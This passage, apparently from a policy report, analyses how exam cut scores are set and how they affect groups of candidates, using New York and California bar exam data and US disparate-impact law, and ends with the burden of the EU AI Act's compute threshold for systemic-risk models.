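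These judges had no reason to suspect false data. Mee, Clauser and Margolis (2013) therefore told three panels about the earlier experiment, warned them that some of the figures were false, and asked them to ignore any they didn't believe. The panels relied on the data less than the earlier judges had, but they still changed their judgments by about the same amount whether a figure was true or false. This is fairly strong evidence that judges can't use their own knowledge of candidates to filter the data, even when they try.

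Older research suggests a smaller influence. In a 1988 study by Norcini, Shea and Kanya, which Fabrey and colleagues summarise, data influenced judges only about a quarter of the time, and the average change per question was small. Most changes were to questions that judges had rated very easy or very hard.

Small changes to the ratings of many questions can add up. In *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores*, Margolis and Clauser (2014) found that all 18 panels they examined, for three medical licensing exams, recommended a significantly different cut score after seeing examinee performance data. For most panels, the difference was large enough to change the failure rate by more than a trivial amount. In an earlier dissertation of the same title, also on 18 such panels, Margolis (2011) found that judges within a panel agreed more closely after seeing the data,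 but that the cut scores didn't move systematically in one direction. Margolis took this as a sign that the judges weren't simply matching their ratings to the data.

That inference is doubtful. Suppose every panel wants about 80 per cent of candidates to pass. A panel whose first cut score would pass 65 per cent will lower it, and a panel whose first cut score would pass 95 per cent will raise it. Both panels are adjusting towards an acceptable pass rate, but their changes show no systematic direction. It would be more informative to check whether the panels' pass rates were closer together after they saw the data than before.

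All of these experiments used data about individual questions. *The Effect of Examinee Pass/Fail Information on the Level of Passing Score*, by Saunders and Linton, studied actual pass rates, which are closer to what people fear will sway a panel. The study's 161 judges sat on seven committees, which dealt with school and college tests of basic skills and a checklist for observing new teachers. Each judge set a passing score, saw how many people would pass and fail at various levels, and could then revise that score. The pass rates had no consistent effect on the average passing score, but judges with extreme recommendations moderated them, which reduced the spread. The result is mildly reassuring, but it has the same weakness as Margolis's, because strict and lenient committees could have moved in opposite directions.

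### Pressure or correction?

Critics of impact data object that judges will drift towards whatever pass rate seems acceptable, so a cut score presented as a judgement about competence partly reflects how many failures people will tolerate. A research article from Cambridge Assessment, *The influence of performance data on awarders estimates in Angoff awarding meetings*, collects related worries. Data on all candidates don't describe the minimally competent ones, whom the judges have to think about. The data may also create artificial agreement, so that the standard no longer reflects what the judges believe.

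Defenders reply that the data expose unrealistic judgements, and simple arithmetic shows how. Suppose a judge estimates that 90 per cent of minimally qualified candidates will answer a question correctly, and then learns that only 40 per cent of all candidates did. Let $q$ be the share of candidates who are at least minimally qualified. Better candidates presumably do no worse than minimally qualified ones, so at least $0.9q$ of all candidates should have answered correctly. That requires

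$$0.9q \le 0.4, \quad \text{or} \quad q \le 0.44.$$

The judge must either accept that most candidates are unqualified or lower the estimate. Most candidates might be unqualified, but a judge who thinks so should say so and have some evidence. This argument is a good defence of showing judges data on individual questions. It works less well for pass rates, because a judge who learns that 45 per cent will fail does not learn which estimates were too high.

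Some boards deal with the worry about all candidates by calculating how a borderline candidate would do. On a common statistical model, a candidate of ability $c$ answers a question of difficulty $d$ correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{e^{c-d}}{1+e^{c-d}}.$$

The board sets $c$ to the ability that its current passing score represents. If $c - d = 1$, the judges learn that 73 per cent of borderline candidates would answer correctly. But this figure is correct only if the current passing score is in the right place. The probabilities for all the questions add up to that score, so a judge who copied every figure would recommend keeping it. These figures therefore pull judges towards the current score, whatever its effects have been.

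A dispute over the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US programme that reports pupils' results as Basic, Proficient or Advanced, shows how much can depend on the data. NAEP has no pass or fail, so its impact data would be the share of pupils at each level. According to Cizek, a 1993 report for the National Academy of Education found evidence that judges couldn't form a stable idea of a borderline pupil, or couldn't keep to it. The report called the Angoff method "fundamentally flawed" and recommended that NAEP stop using it. Other researchers strongly disputed the report's methods and its reading of earlier work. If the report was right, the judges' own estimates contain little information, and performance data would largely determine the standard. Clauser and colleagues' experiments with false data give this some support but don't prove it.

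Whether impact data change the meaning of "pass" depends on what the judges revise. A judge may keep the same minimally qualified lawyer in mind but now think this lawyer would get fewer questions right. That judge has corrected an estimate, and a pass should represent the intended standard more accurately. A judge who accepts a weaker lawyer because too many candidates would fail has changed the standard, even if both judges recommend the same cut score.

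### Hofstee's line

The Dutch psychologist Willem Hofstee wrote in 1983 that decisions to pass or fail people rest on two kinds of premise, "one political and the other cognitive". Judges using his method answer questions about both before anyone sees the results. As Cizek explains, each judge gives the lowest and highest cut scores they would accept, and the lowest and highest failure rates. The lowest cut score should be one the judge would accept even if every candidate reached it, and the highest should be one the judge would accept even if no candidate did.

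The board averages the answers and draws a line between two points. One pairs the lowest cut score with the highest failure rate, and the other pairs the highest cut score with the lowest failure rate. Suppose the judges accept cut scores from 60 to 70 and failure rates from 10 to 30 per cent. The line is then

$$f = 30 - 2(k - 60),$$

where $k$ is the cut score and $f$ is the failure rate. After the exam, the board plots the percentage who would actually fail at each cut score. This curve rises as the cut score rises, while Hofstee's line falls, and the cut score is where they cross. If 10 per cent of candidates would fail at 60 and 20 per cent at 65, the crossing is at 65, since the line also gives 20 per cent there.

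Now suppose that the next year's candidates are weaker, so that 20 per cent would fail at 60 and 30 per cent at 65. If the failure rate rises steadily between those scores, it is $20 + 2(k - 60)$, and the crossing is where

$$20 + 2(k - 60) = 30 - 2(k - 60), \quad \text{so} \quad k = 62.5.$$

The cut score has fallen by 2.5 points and the failure rate has risen to 25 per cent. Someone who scores 63 now passes but would have failed the year before, though the requirements of the profession have not changed. The judges' limits did not require the change either. At the old cut score of 65, 30 per cent of the weaker group would have failed, and the judges had said they would accept both that score and that failure rate. The method lowers the cut score anyway because it always compromises between the two concerns.

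Lowering the passing mark would have been right if the second exam had been harder and the candidates just as good, because the same competence would then have earned fewer marks. But a board can't tell a hard exam from a weak group with Hofstee's method, since both raise the failure rate. Hofstee proposed the method for a test's first use, when nobody has reliable information about how hard the test is or how well the candidates were taught. A board can use it once and afterwards rely on *equating*, a statistical adjustment for differences in difficulty between versions of an exam. Equating lowers the passing mark for a harder exam but not for a weaker group, so more candidates fail when the group is weaker. If the board instead repeats Hofstee's method every year, the level of competence needed to pass changes slightly each time.

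Sometimes the method gives no answer. If 40 per cent of candidates would fail even at a cut score of 60, the curve is above the line's highest point and never meets it within the judges' range. No cut score then meets both the judges' standards and their limits on the failure rate, and somebody has to decide which to give up.

### Beuk's compromise

In Beuk's 1984 method, each judge answers only two questions: what percentage of the marks a candidate should need to pass, and what percentage of candidates the judge expects to pass. The board plots the average answers as a point and draws a line through it to the curve of actual pass rates at each possible cut score. The cut score is where the line meets the curve. Fabrey and colleagues give the slope of the line as the standard deviation of the judges' expected pass rates divided by that of their cut scores.

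The slope makes the method give way on whichever matter the judges disagreed about more. Suppose the average judge wants a cut score of 70 and expects 80 per cent to pass, but only 62 per cent would pass at 70, and the pass rate rises by 2 points for every mark off the cut score. If the judges' cut scores have a standard deviation of 2 and their pass rates one of 8, the slope is 4. Writing $d$ for the change in the cut score,

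$$80 + 4d = 62 - 2d, \quad \text{so} \quad d = -3.$$

The cut score becomes 67, and 68 per cent pass. If the two standard deviations were reversed, so that the judges agreed closely about pass rates but differed widely about the cut score, the slope would be 0.25, the cut score would fall to 62, and 78 per cent would pass.

Beuk's method gives more weight to the matter on which judges agree more, which seems reasonable unless they agree for bad reasons. If all of them remember that 80 per cent passed last year, their expected pass rates will be close together, and the method will give last year's result the most weight. Beuk also asks judges what pass rate they expect, not what rate they would accept. A judge may expect 80 per cent to pass and have no objection if only 62 per cent do, but the formula still lowers the standard to bring the pass rate closer to the expected one.

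Fabrey and colleagues say that boards sometimes use Hofstee's and Beuk's methods alongside a main method such as Angoff's. This is probably their best use. If the Angoff and Hofstee cut scores are far apart, the board has reason to recheck the panel's estimates, but it doesn't have to adopt the Hofstee score, which depends on who happened to sit the exam.

### A price for each error

The remaining approach starts from the harm done by wrong decisions. Let $p$ be the probability that a candidate with a given score is competent. Let $A$ be the loss from passing an incompetent candidate and $B$ the loss from failing a competent one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Passing the candidate has an expected loss of $(1-p)A$, and failing the candidate has an expected loss of $pB$. The board should pass the candidate when passing is no worse than failing:

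$$(1-p)A \le pB, \quad \text{which rearranges to} \quad p \ge \frac{A}{A+B}.$$

If a wrong pass does four times as much harm as a wrong fail, then $A = 4$, $B = 1$, and the board should require a probability of at least 0.8. If the two errors do equal harm, it should require at least 0.5.

The ratio $A/B$ is the weight $w$ from the earlier bar exam figures. In that example, candidates who scored between the two lines had a two-thirds chance of being ready, so the higher line was better only when $w$ exceeded 2.

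To turn a required probability into a cut score, a board needs to know how competence is related to scores. In the *contrasting groups* method, judges who know the candidates and the work classify each candidate as competent or not, and the board plots the percentage judged competent at each score. Cizek reports that Samuel Livingston and Michael Zieky suggested setting the cut score where this percentage is 50. By the rule above, that choice implies a value judgment that passing an incompetent candidate is as bad as failing a competent one, which hardly anyone believes about airline pilots.

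Suppose that half of the candidates who score 610 are competent, and that the odds of competence at a score $x$ are $e^{(x-610)/s}$, where a smaller $s$ means that the exam separates competent from incompetent candidates more sharply. The required odds are $A/B$, so the cut score is

$$x = 610 + s \ln\frac{A}{B}.$$

With $A/B = 4$, the cut score is about 617 when $s = 5$ and about 638 when $s = 20$. People who disagree about how bad the errors are will therefore disagree much more about the cut score when the exam is imprecise, and could nearly ignore their disagreement when it is very precise.

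When the candidates are weaker, the rule raises the cut score, whereas Hofstee's method would lower it. Suppose the figures above come from a year in which half of the candidates were competent, and that next year only a third are. The odds of competence at every score are then halved, because a given score is more likely to be a lucky result for someone incompetent. With $s = 5$, the cut score has to rise from about 617 to about 620 to keep the required odds at 4 to 1. The rule is meant to protect clients from candidates who are probably incompetent, while Hofstee's method is meant to keep the failure rate tolerable. But a candidate who scores 618 in the second year could complain with some justice of having failed because of who else sat the exam.

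Expected loss separates facts from values better than the other methods. Evidence about candidates determines $p$, and the board has to state $A$ and $B$ openly. Cizek observes that the same choice is often tacit in other methods. Jaeger, for example, takes a median cut score from each group with a stake in the result and suggests using the lowest, which implies a belief about which error is worse. Cizek recommends that panel training include discussion of how serious each error is.

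The rule does change how people should read a result. When the board requires a 0.8 probability of competence, someone at 0.75 fails despite being three times as likely to be competent as not. Most people just below the line will be competent, so the board can't honestly tell them that they fell short of the performance standard, only that it isn't sure enough that they met it, given the harm a mistake would do to the public.

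The rule also assumes that each error does the same harm however many there are, which is a poor assumption when errors can cause a shortage. Failing ten competent lawyers a year might do a state little harm beyond the harm to those ten, while failing a hundred might leave whole counties without a lawyer. Suppose $A$ is 4 and the board starts with $B = 1$, which gives a required probability of 0.8. If so many people then fail that the harm from each wrongly failed lawyer rises from 1 to 2, the required probability should be $4/6$, or about 0.67. But at 0.67 fewer people fail, the shortage eases, and $B$ falls again. The board therefore has to look for a cut score that is still right given the shortage it causes.

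## How do cut-score studies treat adverse impact?

An exam has an *adverse impact* on a group that passes much less often than another, whatever the cause. A board can check for this by comparing pass rates for men and women, for racial groups, or for graduates of different kinds of law school. Researchers have measured how adverse impact changes with the bar exam's passing score in New York and California. Their results show fairly clearly who would pass at each score, but they fit very different explanations of the gap between groups.

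### The four-fifths ratio

The usual yardstick comes from employment law. In 1978 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which set out how employers should check their tests for adverse impact. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If 60 per cent of men pass a test and 45 per cent of women do, the ratio is

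$$\frac{45}{60} = 0.75,$$

which is too low.

The Guidelines let an employer keep using a test with adverse impact after showing that it is valid for the job. They therefore treat adverse impact much as Messick did, as a reason to look for a flaw and not as proof of one. Bar exams are used for licensing rather than hiring, so for them the ratio is a convenient measure and not a legal test.

The ratio does not depend on how many people are involved. Suppose one employer hires 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women. The ratio is 0.7, but chance could easily produce a difference of three people. Another employer hires 9,000 of 10,000 men and 8,000 of 10,000 women. That ratio is 0.89, well above the four-fifths line, but chance would almost never produce so large a gap in groups of that size. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* shows that the rule can often lead to large errors in both directions.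 The regulation allows for this with exceptions for small numbers and for smaller differences that are significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

Some critics would replace the ratio with a test of statistical significance. In *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, Cascio and Aguinis (2001) think such tests can help but warn that people misread them. A significant result doesn't show that a gap is large, and a test on a small sample can miss a real gap. They also quote a 1987 appeals court decision, *Palmer v. Shultz*, which lists three possible causes of a disparity: unlawful discrimination, a legitimate difference, and chance. Statistics can make chance an unlikely explanation, but a court can't use them to determine which of the other two is the cause.

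### Fifteen points in New York

In September 2004 New York's bar examiners announced that they would raise the passing score from 660 to 675, on a scale that runs to 1,000, in three annual steps of five points. In *Impact of the Increase in the Passing Score on the New York Bar Examination*, Mroch, Kane and colleagues (2007) took the scores from a single sitting, in February 2006, and counted how many people in each group would have passed at 660, 665, 670 and 675.

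| Candidates | Pass at 660 | Pass at 675 |
|---|---|---|
| US-educated, first attempt | 75% | 71% |
| of these, White | 80% | 76% |
| of these, Black | 55% | 49% |
| US-educated, repeating | 46% | 39% |
| Foreign-educated, first attempt | 39% | 34% |
| Foreign-educated, repeating | 29% | 23% |

Among first-time candidates educated in the US, the ratio of the Black pass rate to the White pass rate is $55/80 = 0.69$ at the lower passing score and $49/76 = 0.64$ at the higher one, both well below four-fifths. Raising the passing score would fail about one in twenty of the White candidates who passed at 660 and about one in nine of the Black candidates who did. Black candidates averaged 671, which is between the two passing scores, while White candidates averaged 720. Kane and Kane describe this pattern, in which a small change in the passing score most affects the group whose typical member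 scores near it.

The fall from 0.69 to 0.64 involves very few people. Mroch and colleagues' percentages for each group imply that only about 85 of the 843 first-time US-educated candidates were Black, so a drop of six percentage points amounts to about five candidates. The ratio might have been noticeably different in another February.

Whether the higher score is worse for Black candidates relative to White ones also depends on the measure. The gap in pass rates grows slightly, from 25 percentage points at 660 to 27 at 675. But Black candidates fail 2.25 times as often as White candidates at 660 ($45/20$) and about 2.1 times as often at 675 ($51/24$), so the disparity seems to shrink when we compare failure rates.

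A simple model shows how much the ratio depends on the cut score. It assumes that scores in two groups follow bell curves with New York's averages of 720 and 671, each with a standard deviation of 70. The standard deviation is a guess, but it gives pass rates close to the real ones.

| Passing score | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 95.7% | 84.5% | 11.2 points | 0.88 |
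| 660 | 80.4% | 56.2% | 24.2 points | 0.70 |
| 675 | 74.0% | 47.7% | 26.3 points | 0.65 |
| 780 | 19.6% | 6.0% | 13.6 points | 0.31 |

The gap in average scores is 49 points in every row. An exam with this gap satisfies the four-fifths rule at a cut score of 600 and fails it badly at 780, although the questions, the candidates and the meaning of the scores are the same. A low ratio alone is therefore not evidence that something is wrong with an exam, because a board can produce one from almost any difference in averages by setting the cut score high enough.

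Mroch and colleagues assumed that changing the passing score would not change anyone's score. They thought this reasonable for steps of five points, and using one fixed set of results lets them exclude everything else that varies from year to year. It also means that a higher passing score can never raise a pass rate in their analysis. In practice, as they point out, candidates might study harder, law schools might change their courses, and some people might decide not to sit the exam. The examiners had announced the increases well in advance, so some candidates in February 2006 may already have been preparing for a tougher exam.

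These responses could widen or narrow the gap. If only candidates with savings can afford to study for longer, a higher cut score will widen the gap by more than the study predicts. If law schools respond by giving more help to students who are likely to fail, the gap could narrow.

New York made the first increase, to 665, in July 2005. By June 2007 the other two were on hold.

### California's lower score

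Candidates who fail a bar exam can usually try again, so pass rates from one sitting overstate how many people the exam permanently keeps out of the profession. In *Examining the California Cut Score*, Winick, Quintanilla and colleagues (2020) therefore followed individuals across sittings, using records of 85,727 people who took California's exam between February 2009 and February 2019. With the passing score at 1440, 80.5% of White candidates eventually passed, compared with 71.5% of Asian, 69.5% of Hispanic and 53.1% of Black candidates. The ratios to the White rate are 0.89, 0.86 and 0.66, so even after retakes the Black pass rate was well below four-fifths of the White rate.

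Winick and colleagues then applied lower passing scores to the same records. At 1300, the gap between White and Black candidates would have been 14.5 percentage points instead of 27.4. According to Bloomberg Law, the study estimated that California would have gained 1,154 Black lawyers, 1,709 Hispanic, 2,930 Asian and 6,457 White. The number of Black lawyers would have risen by 15.1 per cent and the number of White lawyers by 4.9 per cent, though more than half of the extra lawyers in these four groups would have been White.

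Records like these are better for simulating a lower passing score than a higher one. People stop taking the exam once they pass, so nobody knows how those who passed at 1440 would have done in further attempts to reach 1480. Simulating a lower score involves some guesswork too. Someone who scored 1280 and gave up might have tried again if 1300 had been enough.

According to Winick and colleagues, the State Bar of California apparently chose its old passing score of 1440 in 1987 or earlier, without any standard-setting study. When the state's Supreme Court asked for one in 2017, twenty experts judged which written answers showed minimum competence. Their median result was 1439, which seemed to strongly support the old score. Critics objected that the study had ignored the multiple-choice questions and given the panel confusing instructions. The court kept 1440 while it waited for more research,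 then lowered the score to 1390 in 2020. Its stated reasons included the exam studies' findings and the fact that only one other state had a standard as high as the old one.

According to Bloomberg Law, 28.5 per cent more Hispanic first-time candidates passed the next exam, in October 2020, than passed in July 2019. The increases were 25.8 per cent for Asian candidates, 23.9 per cent for Black candidates and 20.8 per cent for White candidates. If these figures reflect pass rates and not a change in who took the exam, the ratio of the Black pass rate to the White one rose by a factor of $1.239/1.208$, or about 1.03, so a ratio of 0.60 would have become 0.62.

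Some of the increase had other causes. The October exam was online for the first time, and the examiners had cut the number of multiple-choice questions from 200 to 100. Several other states that moved their exams online also reported higher pass rates that year. The State Bar estimated that the new passing score had raised the pass rate by about 15 per cent, which is less than the increase for any of the four groups.

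In March 2021 Rhode Island lowered its passing score from 276 to 270. One of its judges dissented, arguing that the court should be cautious about changing a safeguard for the public. States have since had to choose a new passing score for the NextGen exam. Once they have scores for each group, those that choose 620, like Ohio, instead of 610, like Washington, can repeat New York's calculation to see which candidates score between 610 and 620.

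### Do disciplinary records show that a high score is useless?

Adverse impact is easier to accept if a high passing score protects clients, but Winick and colleagues argue that it does not. They compared passing scores with American Bar Association figures on lawyer discipline from up to 48 jurisdictions between 2013 and 2018, and found no relationship between a state's passing score and its number of complaints, formal charges or disciplinary actions.

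Disciplinary records are a poor measure of lawyers' competence, however. A lawyer who steals from clients may know the law well, and one who gives bad advice may never face a complaint, because the client doesn't realise it was bad. States also differ in how strictly they police lawyers. If cautious states set high passing scores and also investigate more complaints, the extra investigations could hide a real benefit of the high scores.

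Even a substantial difference in competence might barely affect a state's overall figures. Suppose that authorities discipline 0.3 per cent of a state's lawyers each year. A lower passing score then adds 5 lawyers for every 100, and the newcomers face discipline twice as often as the rest. The new rate is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.3 + 5 \times 0.6}{105} \approx 0.314 \text{ per cent}.$$

A comparison of 48 jurisdictions with different rules and habits would be very unlikely to detect this relationship, so finding none is weak evidence that none exists. Cascio and Aguinis warn of this problem with small samples in general.

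These weaknesses don't justify the higher score either. Under the *Standards*, a state that turns people away to protect clients needs some evidence that doing so protects them. If the best available comparison doesn't show that benefit, a state with a high passing score must weigh a large, well-measured harm against a benefit it has mostly assumed.

California's change makes a better study possible, because people who score between 1390 and 1439 can now practise there. Researchers could compare them with lawyers who scored just above 1440 and are subject to the same disciplinary system. They would need thousands of lawyers in each group. Client complaints or supervisors' ratings would be more informative than formal discipline.

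### A flaw in the exam or a difference in preparation?

Under Messick's condition, the gap counts against validity only if it comes from a flaw in the exam. Neither the New York nor the California simulation can show whether it does. Both start from the scores candidates received, and they would give the same pass rates whether those scores reflected unequal schooling or badly written questions.

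The State Bar of California examined individual questions from 20 exams, held from July 2009 to February 2019, for signs that they worked differently for different groups. It found no major areas of concern, though it recommended further work. This counts against the idea that a few biased questions explain the gap between groups. But such an analysis usually uses total scores to measure candidates' overall ability. If slow reading lowered one group's scores by ten points, spread evenly over the whole exam, the analysis would match its members with weaker candidates from the other group and might find nothing wrong with any question.

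In the New York results, groups that did well on the essays also tended to do well on the multiple-choice questions, so a fault in only one of these formats probably doesn't explain the racial gap. Time pressure could still affect both. But women did somewhat better on the essays and men on one of the multiple-choice sections. These differences roughly cancelled out, and the pass rates for men and women were nearly equal. One of the formats might still reward something unrelated to practising law. So an exam can have a flaw without having an adverse impact, and a board that looks only at pass rates will miss it.

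Several kinds of evidence would help more:

- **Different conditions.** A board could relax the time limits for comparable candidates, or simplify the wording of the same legal problems, and see whether the gap shrinks.
- **Earlier results.** Mroch and colleagues combined exam scores with law-school grades and admission test scores. If Black and White candidates with the same grades did equally well on the bar exam, most of the gap probably arose earlier, unless law-school exams have the same flaw.
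- **Later work.** Suppose that lawyers from two groups all scored 615, but supervisors who didn't know their scores rated one group's work clearly higher. The exam would be underestimating that group.
- **Missing skills.** A board could assess interviewing or negotiation separately and see whether the gap is smaller there. The NextGen exam puts more emphasis on practical skills than the old one, so comparing the gaps on the two exams would be a start.

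The study of later work depends on the quality of the ratings. Cascio and Aguinis point out that measures of job performance can leave out important work or include irrelevant things, the same two flaws Messick described. Exams also tend to measure what people can do when they know someone is watching. In a study of workers at a large organisation, this was only slightly related to how they typically worked.

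Preparation is a harder case because it may or may not meet Messick's condition. A candidate who has to work full-time before the exam may learn less law than one who can study all day. Their scores then accurately reflect a difference in knowledge, even if its cause is unfair. But if the second candidate has mainly bought practice at guessing what the examiners want, the extra marks are irrelevant variance. Researchers could measure how much preparation affects the gap by offering a free course to randomly chosen candidates. To find out which kind of preparation it was, they would also have to check whether the course made anyone a better lawyer.

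Part of the harm can also come from ordinary imprecision, which fits neither side of the condition very well. Suppose an exam passes 95 per cent of candidates who are clearly ready to practise and 60 per cent of those who are barely ready, regardless of their group. Group A has 600 clearly ready and 200 barely ready candidates, and group B has 200 and 300. The exam wrongly fails

$$\frac{0.05 \times 600 + 0.4 \times 200}{800} \approx 14\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{0.05 \times 200 + 0.4 \times 300}{500} = 26\%$$

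of the ready candidates in groups A and B. It treats equally ready people alike, and no irrelevant skill affects the result. Yet ready candidates from group B are nearly twice as likely to fail, because more of them are close to the line. A more precise exam would reduce the difference in errors without removing the difference in readiness.

### Why not use a separate line for each group?

In the 1980s the US Employment Service, which referred job-seekers to employers, removed the gap in scores between racial groups by reporting each applicant's rank on the General Aptitude Test Battery within his or her own racial group, a practice known as *within-group norming*. If the average score was 100 in one group and 90 in another, an applicant with the average score for either group was reported at the 50th percentile. A National Research Council panel supported a form of score adjustment in 1989,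 partly because the test predicted job performance only modestly and its errors disproportionately affected capable minority applicants.

The opposing argument is that two applicants with the same score could be treated differently purely because of race, with one getting a referral and the other not. Messick's objection was about meaning, since an employer can no longer tell from a rank within a group how the applicant compares with everyone else.

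The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers and referral agencies from adjusting scores on employment tests, using different cut-offs, or otherwise altering the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The act also wrote liability for adverse impact, which lawyers call *disparate impact*, into statute. An employer whose test produces a large gap between groups can therefore improve the test, replace it, or change the cut-off for everyone.

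The ban concerns employment, but a state board that set different passing scores by race would also face serious constitutional objections. Neither New York nor California considered doing so, and their studies applied each hypothetical score to every candidate.

### Federal policy since 2025

Under the 1991 act, someone who challenges a test must first show that it causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the test relates to the job and is "consistent with business necessity". Even then, the challenger can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

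The law is still in force, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. In April 2025 an executive order directed agencies to abandon disparate impact under the civil rights laws. *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* (Paretti, 2025) describes an internal memo under which the EEOC would close, by the end of that September, almost all charges based only on disparate impact. The people who filed those charges could still sue on their own.

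The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further in June 2026, concluding in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. On the office's reading, aptitude tests and similar requirements are presumed to be related to the job, and an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. Challengers would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative exists.

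The Guidelines treat a large adverse impact as a reason to ask whether a test measures what the job requires, whereas the Office of Legal Counsel treats it as at most a clue that the employer meant to discriminate. Under the Office's view, an employer who had carelessly chosen an irrelevant test would have much less to fear, as long as the test seemed plausible.

The Office argues mainly that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, and validation is expensive. The Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for just one kind of validity study. The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city, which had no strong evidence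 that keeping the results would have made it liable.

Former leaders of the federal equal-employment agencies disagree with the opinion, as Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports. They argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. The statute also requires "necessity", which normally means more than convenience. The opinion's reading therefore depends on its constitutional argument, and courts don't have to accept it.

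The Office of Legal Counsel holds that even a neutral rule is intentional discrimination if officials adopt it to alter the racial balance. Under that view, a state that lowered its bar exam passing score for everyone would face less legal risk if it acted to relieve a shortage of lawyers than if it acted to narrow the gap between Black and White candidates, even if the new score and its effects were identical.

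Federal agencies are withdrawing the Guidelines. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that two agencies other than the EEOC removed the Guidelines or references to them from their regulations during 2026. On October 16 the EEOC sent the White House a final rule to withdraw the main parts of its own version, projected to take effect in January 2027. The rule would not repeal the 1991 act, and private plaintiffs could still sue. Fourteen state attorneys general have said that disparate-impact liability remains enforceable, and New Jersey and Illinois have extended their own rules to AI hiring tools. The four-fifths ratio may also outlast the regulation, because some vendors of these tools use it in their audits.

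The EEOC also plans to stop requiring employers to keep the records needed to calculate adverse impact. According to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026), the agency sent the White House a separate rule in November to end annual reports on the race and sex of employees. Without such records, it will be harder to find out whether an employer's test has an adverse impact. Bar exams would be less affected, since New York's study used an optional survey of candidates and California's used the State Bar's own data.

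## What burden does an AI threshold impose?

New York's bar examiners could count the scores they already had to find out how many people would fail at a higher passing score. A regulator can do something similar for AI by counting the models above each possible line. But the burden also depends on what developers above the line must do that they wouldn't have done anyway, and on what this costs them and the people who use their models. These costs are much harder to establish than the duties, which are easy to list.

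### The European line and the duties above it

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on general-purpose models only if they have *systemic risk*. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

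Developers can dispute the presumption. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a developer should notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, and may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, this argument must rest on what the model can do. The Act therefore accepts that some models above the threshold may pose no systemic risk, but the developer has to prove it.

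If few developers dispute the presumption, that won't show that false alarms are rare. Suppose the extra duties would cost a developer €5 million, preparing the argument would cost €1 million, and the developer puts its chance of success at $p$. Disputing the presumption is worthwhile only if

$$5p > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.2.$$

A developer that gives itself a 10 per cent chance will accept the duties even if its model is harmless.

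Every developer of a general-purpose model has some duties, whatever the model's compute, so the threshold's burden is only what crossing it adds. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists both sets of duties. The basic ones are to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Above the threshold, developers must also test the model for weaknesses and misuse, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. They also lose the documentation exemptions that apply to some open-source models, because those don't cover models with systemic risk.

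How much work this involves depends partly on a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies including OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one of the Code's commitments. A developer has to allocate four responsibilities (overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance) and give the people responsible "appropriate" staff, money, information and computing power. That could mean a handful of employees at one company and a large department at another, so nobody can work out the cost from the commitment's text.

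Enforcement began only recently. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It sent its first binding requests for information that month. Arab48 describes more than 30 companies answering questions about safety and security. But Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* distinguishes two sets of requests and links the figure of 30 to companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably right. If so, most of those companies were answering for a basic duty, and the number is little evidence of the threshold's burden.

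### Who can move the line?

The Commission can change the figure of $10^{25}$ without a new act of parliament. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary for the threshold "to reflect the state of the art", for instance when better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the aim as continuing to single out the most advanced models, and mentions a new figure and additional thresholds as possibilities.

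Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold for a different reason, to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, also supported a revision. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from that February listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. In April, though, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. Lawmakers amended other parts of the Act that summer, but the text in force on 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at $10^{25}$.

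The two reasons for raising the line can be hard to distinguish, just as outsiders can't easily tell whether a panel used pass rates to check its estimates or to reach a target. If a hundred models are above the line, the Commission could reasonably conclude that the line no longer singles out the most advanced ones, but a government that simply wanted fewer of its companies to have extra duties would cite the same number.

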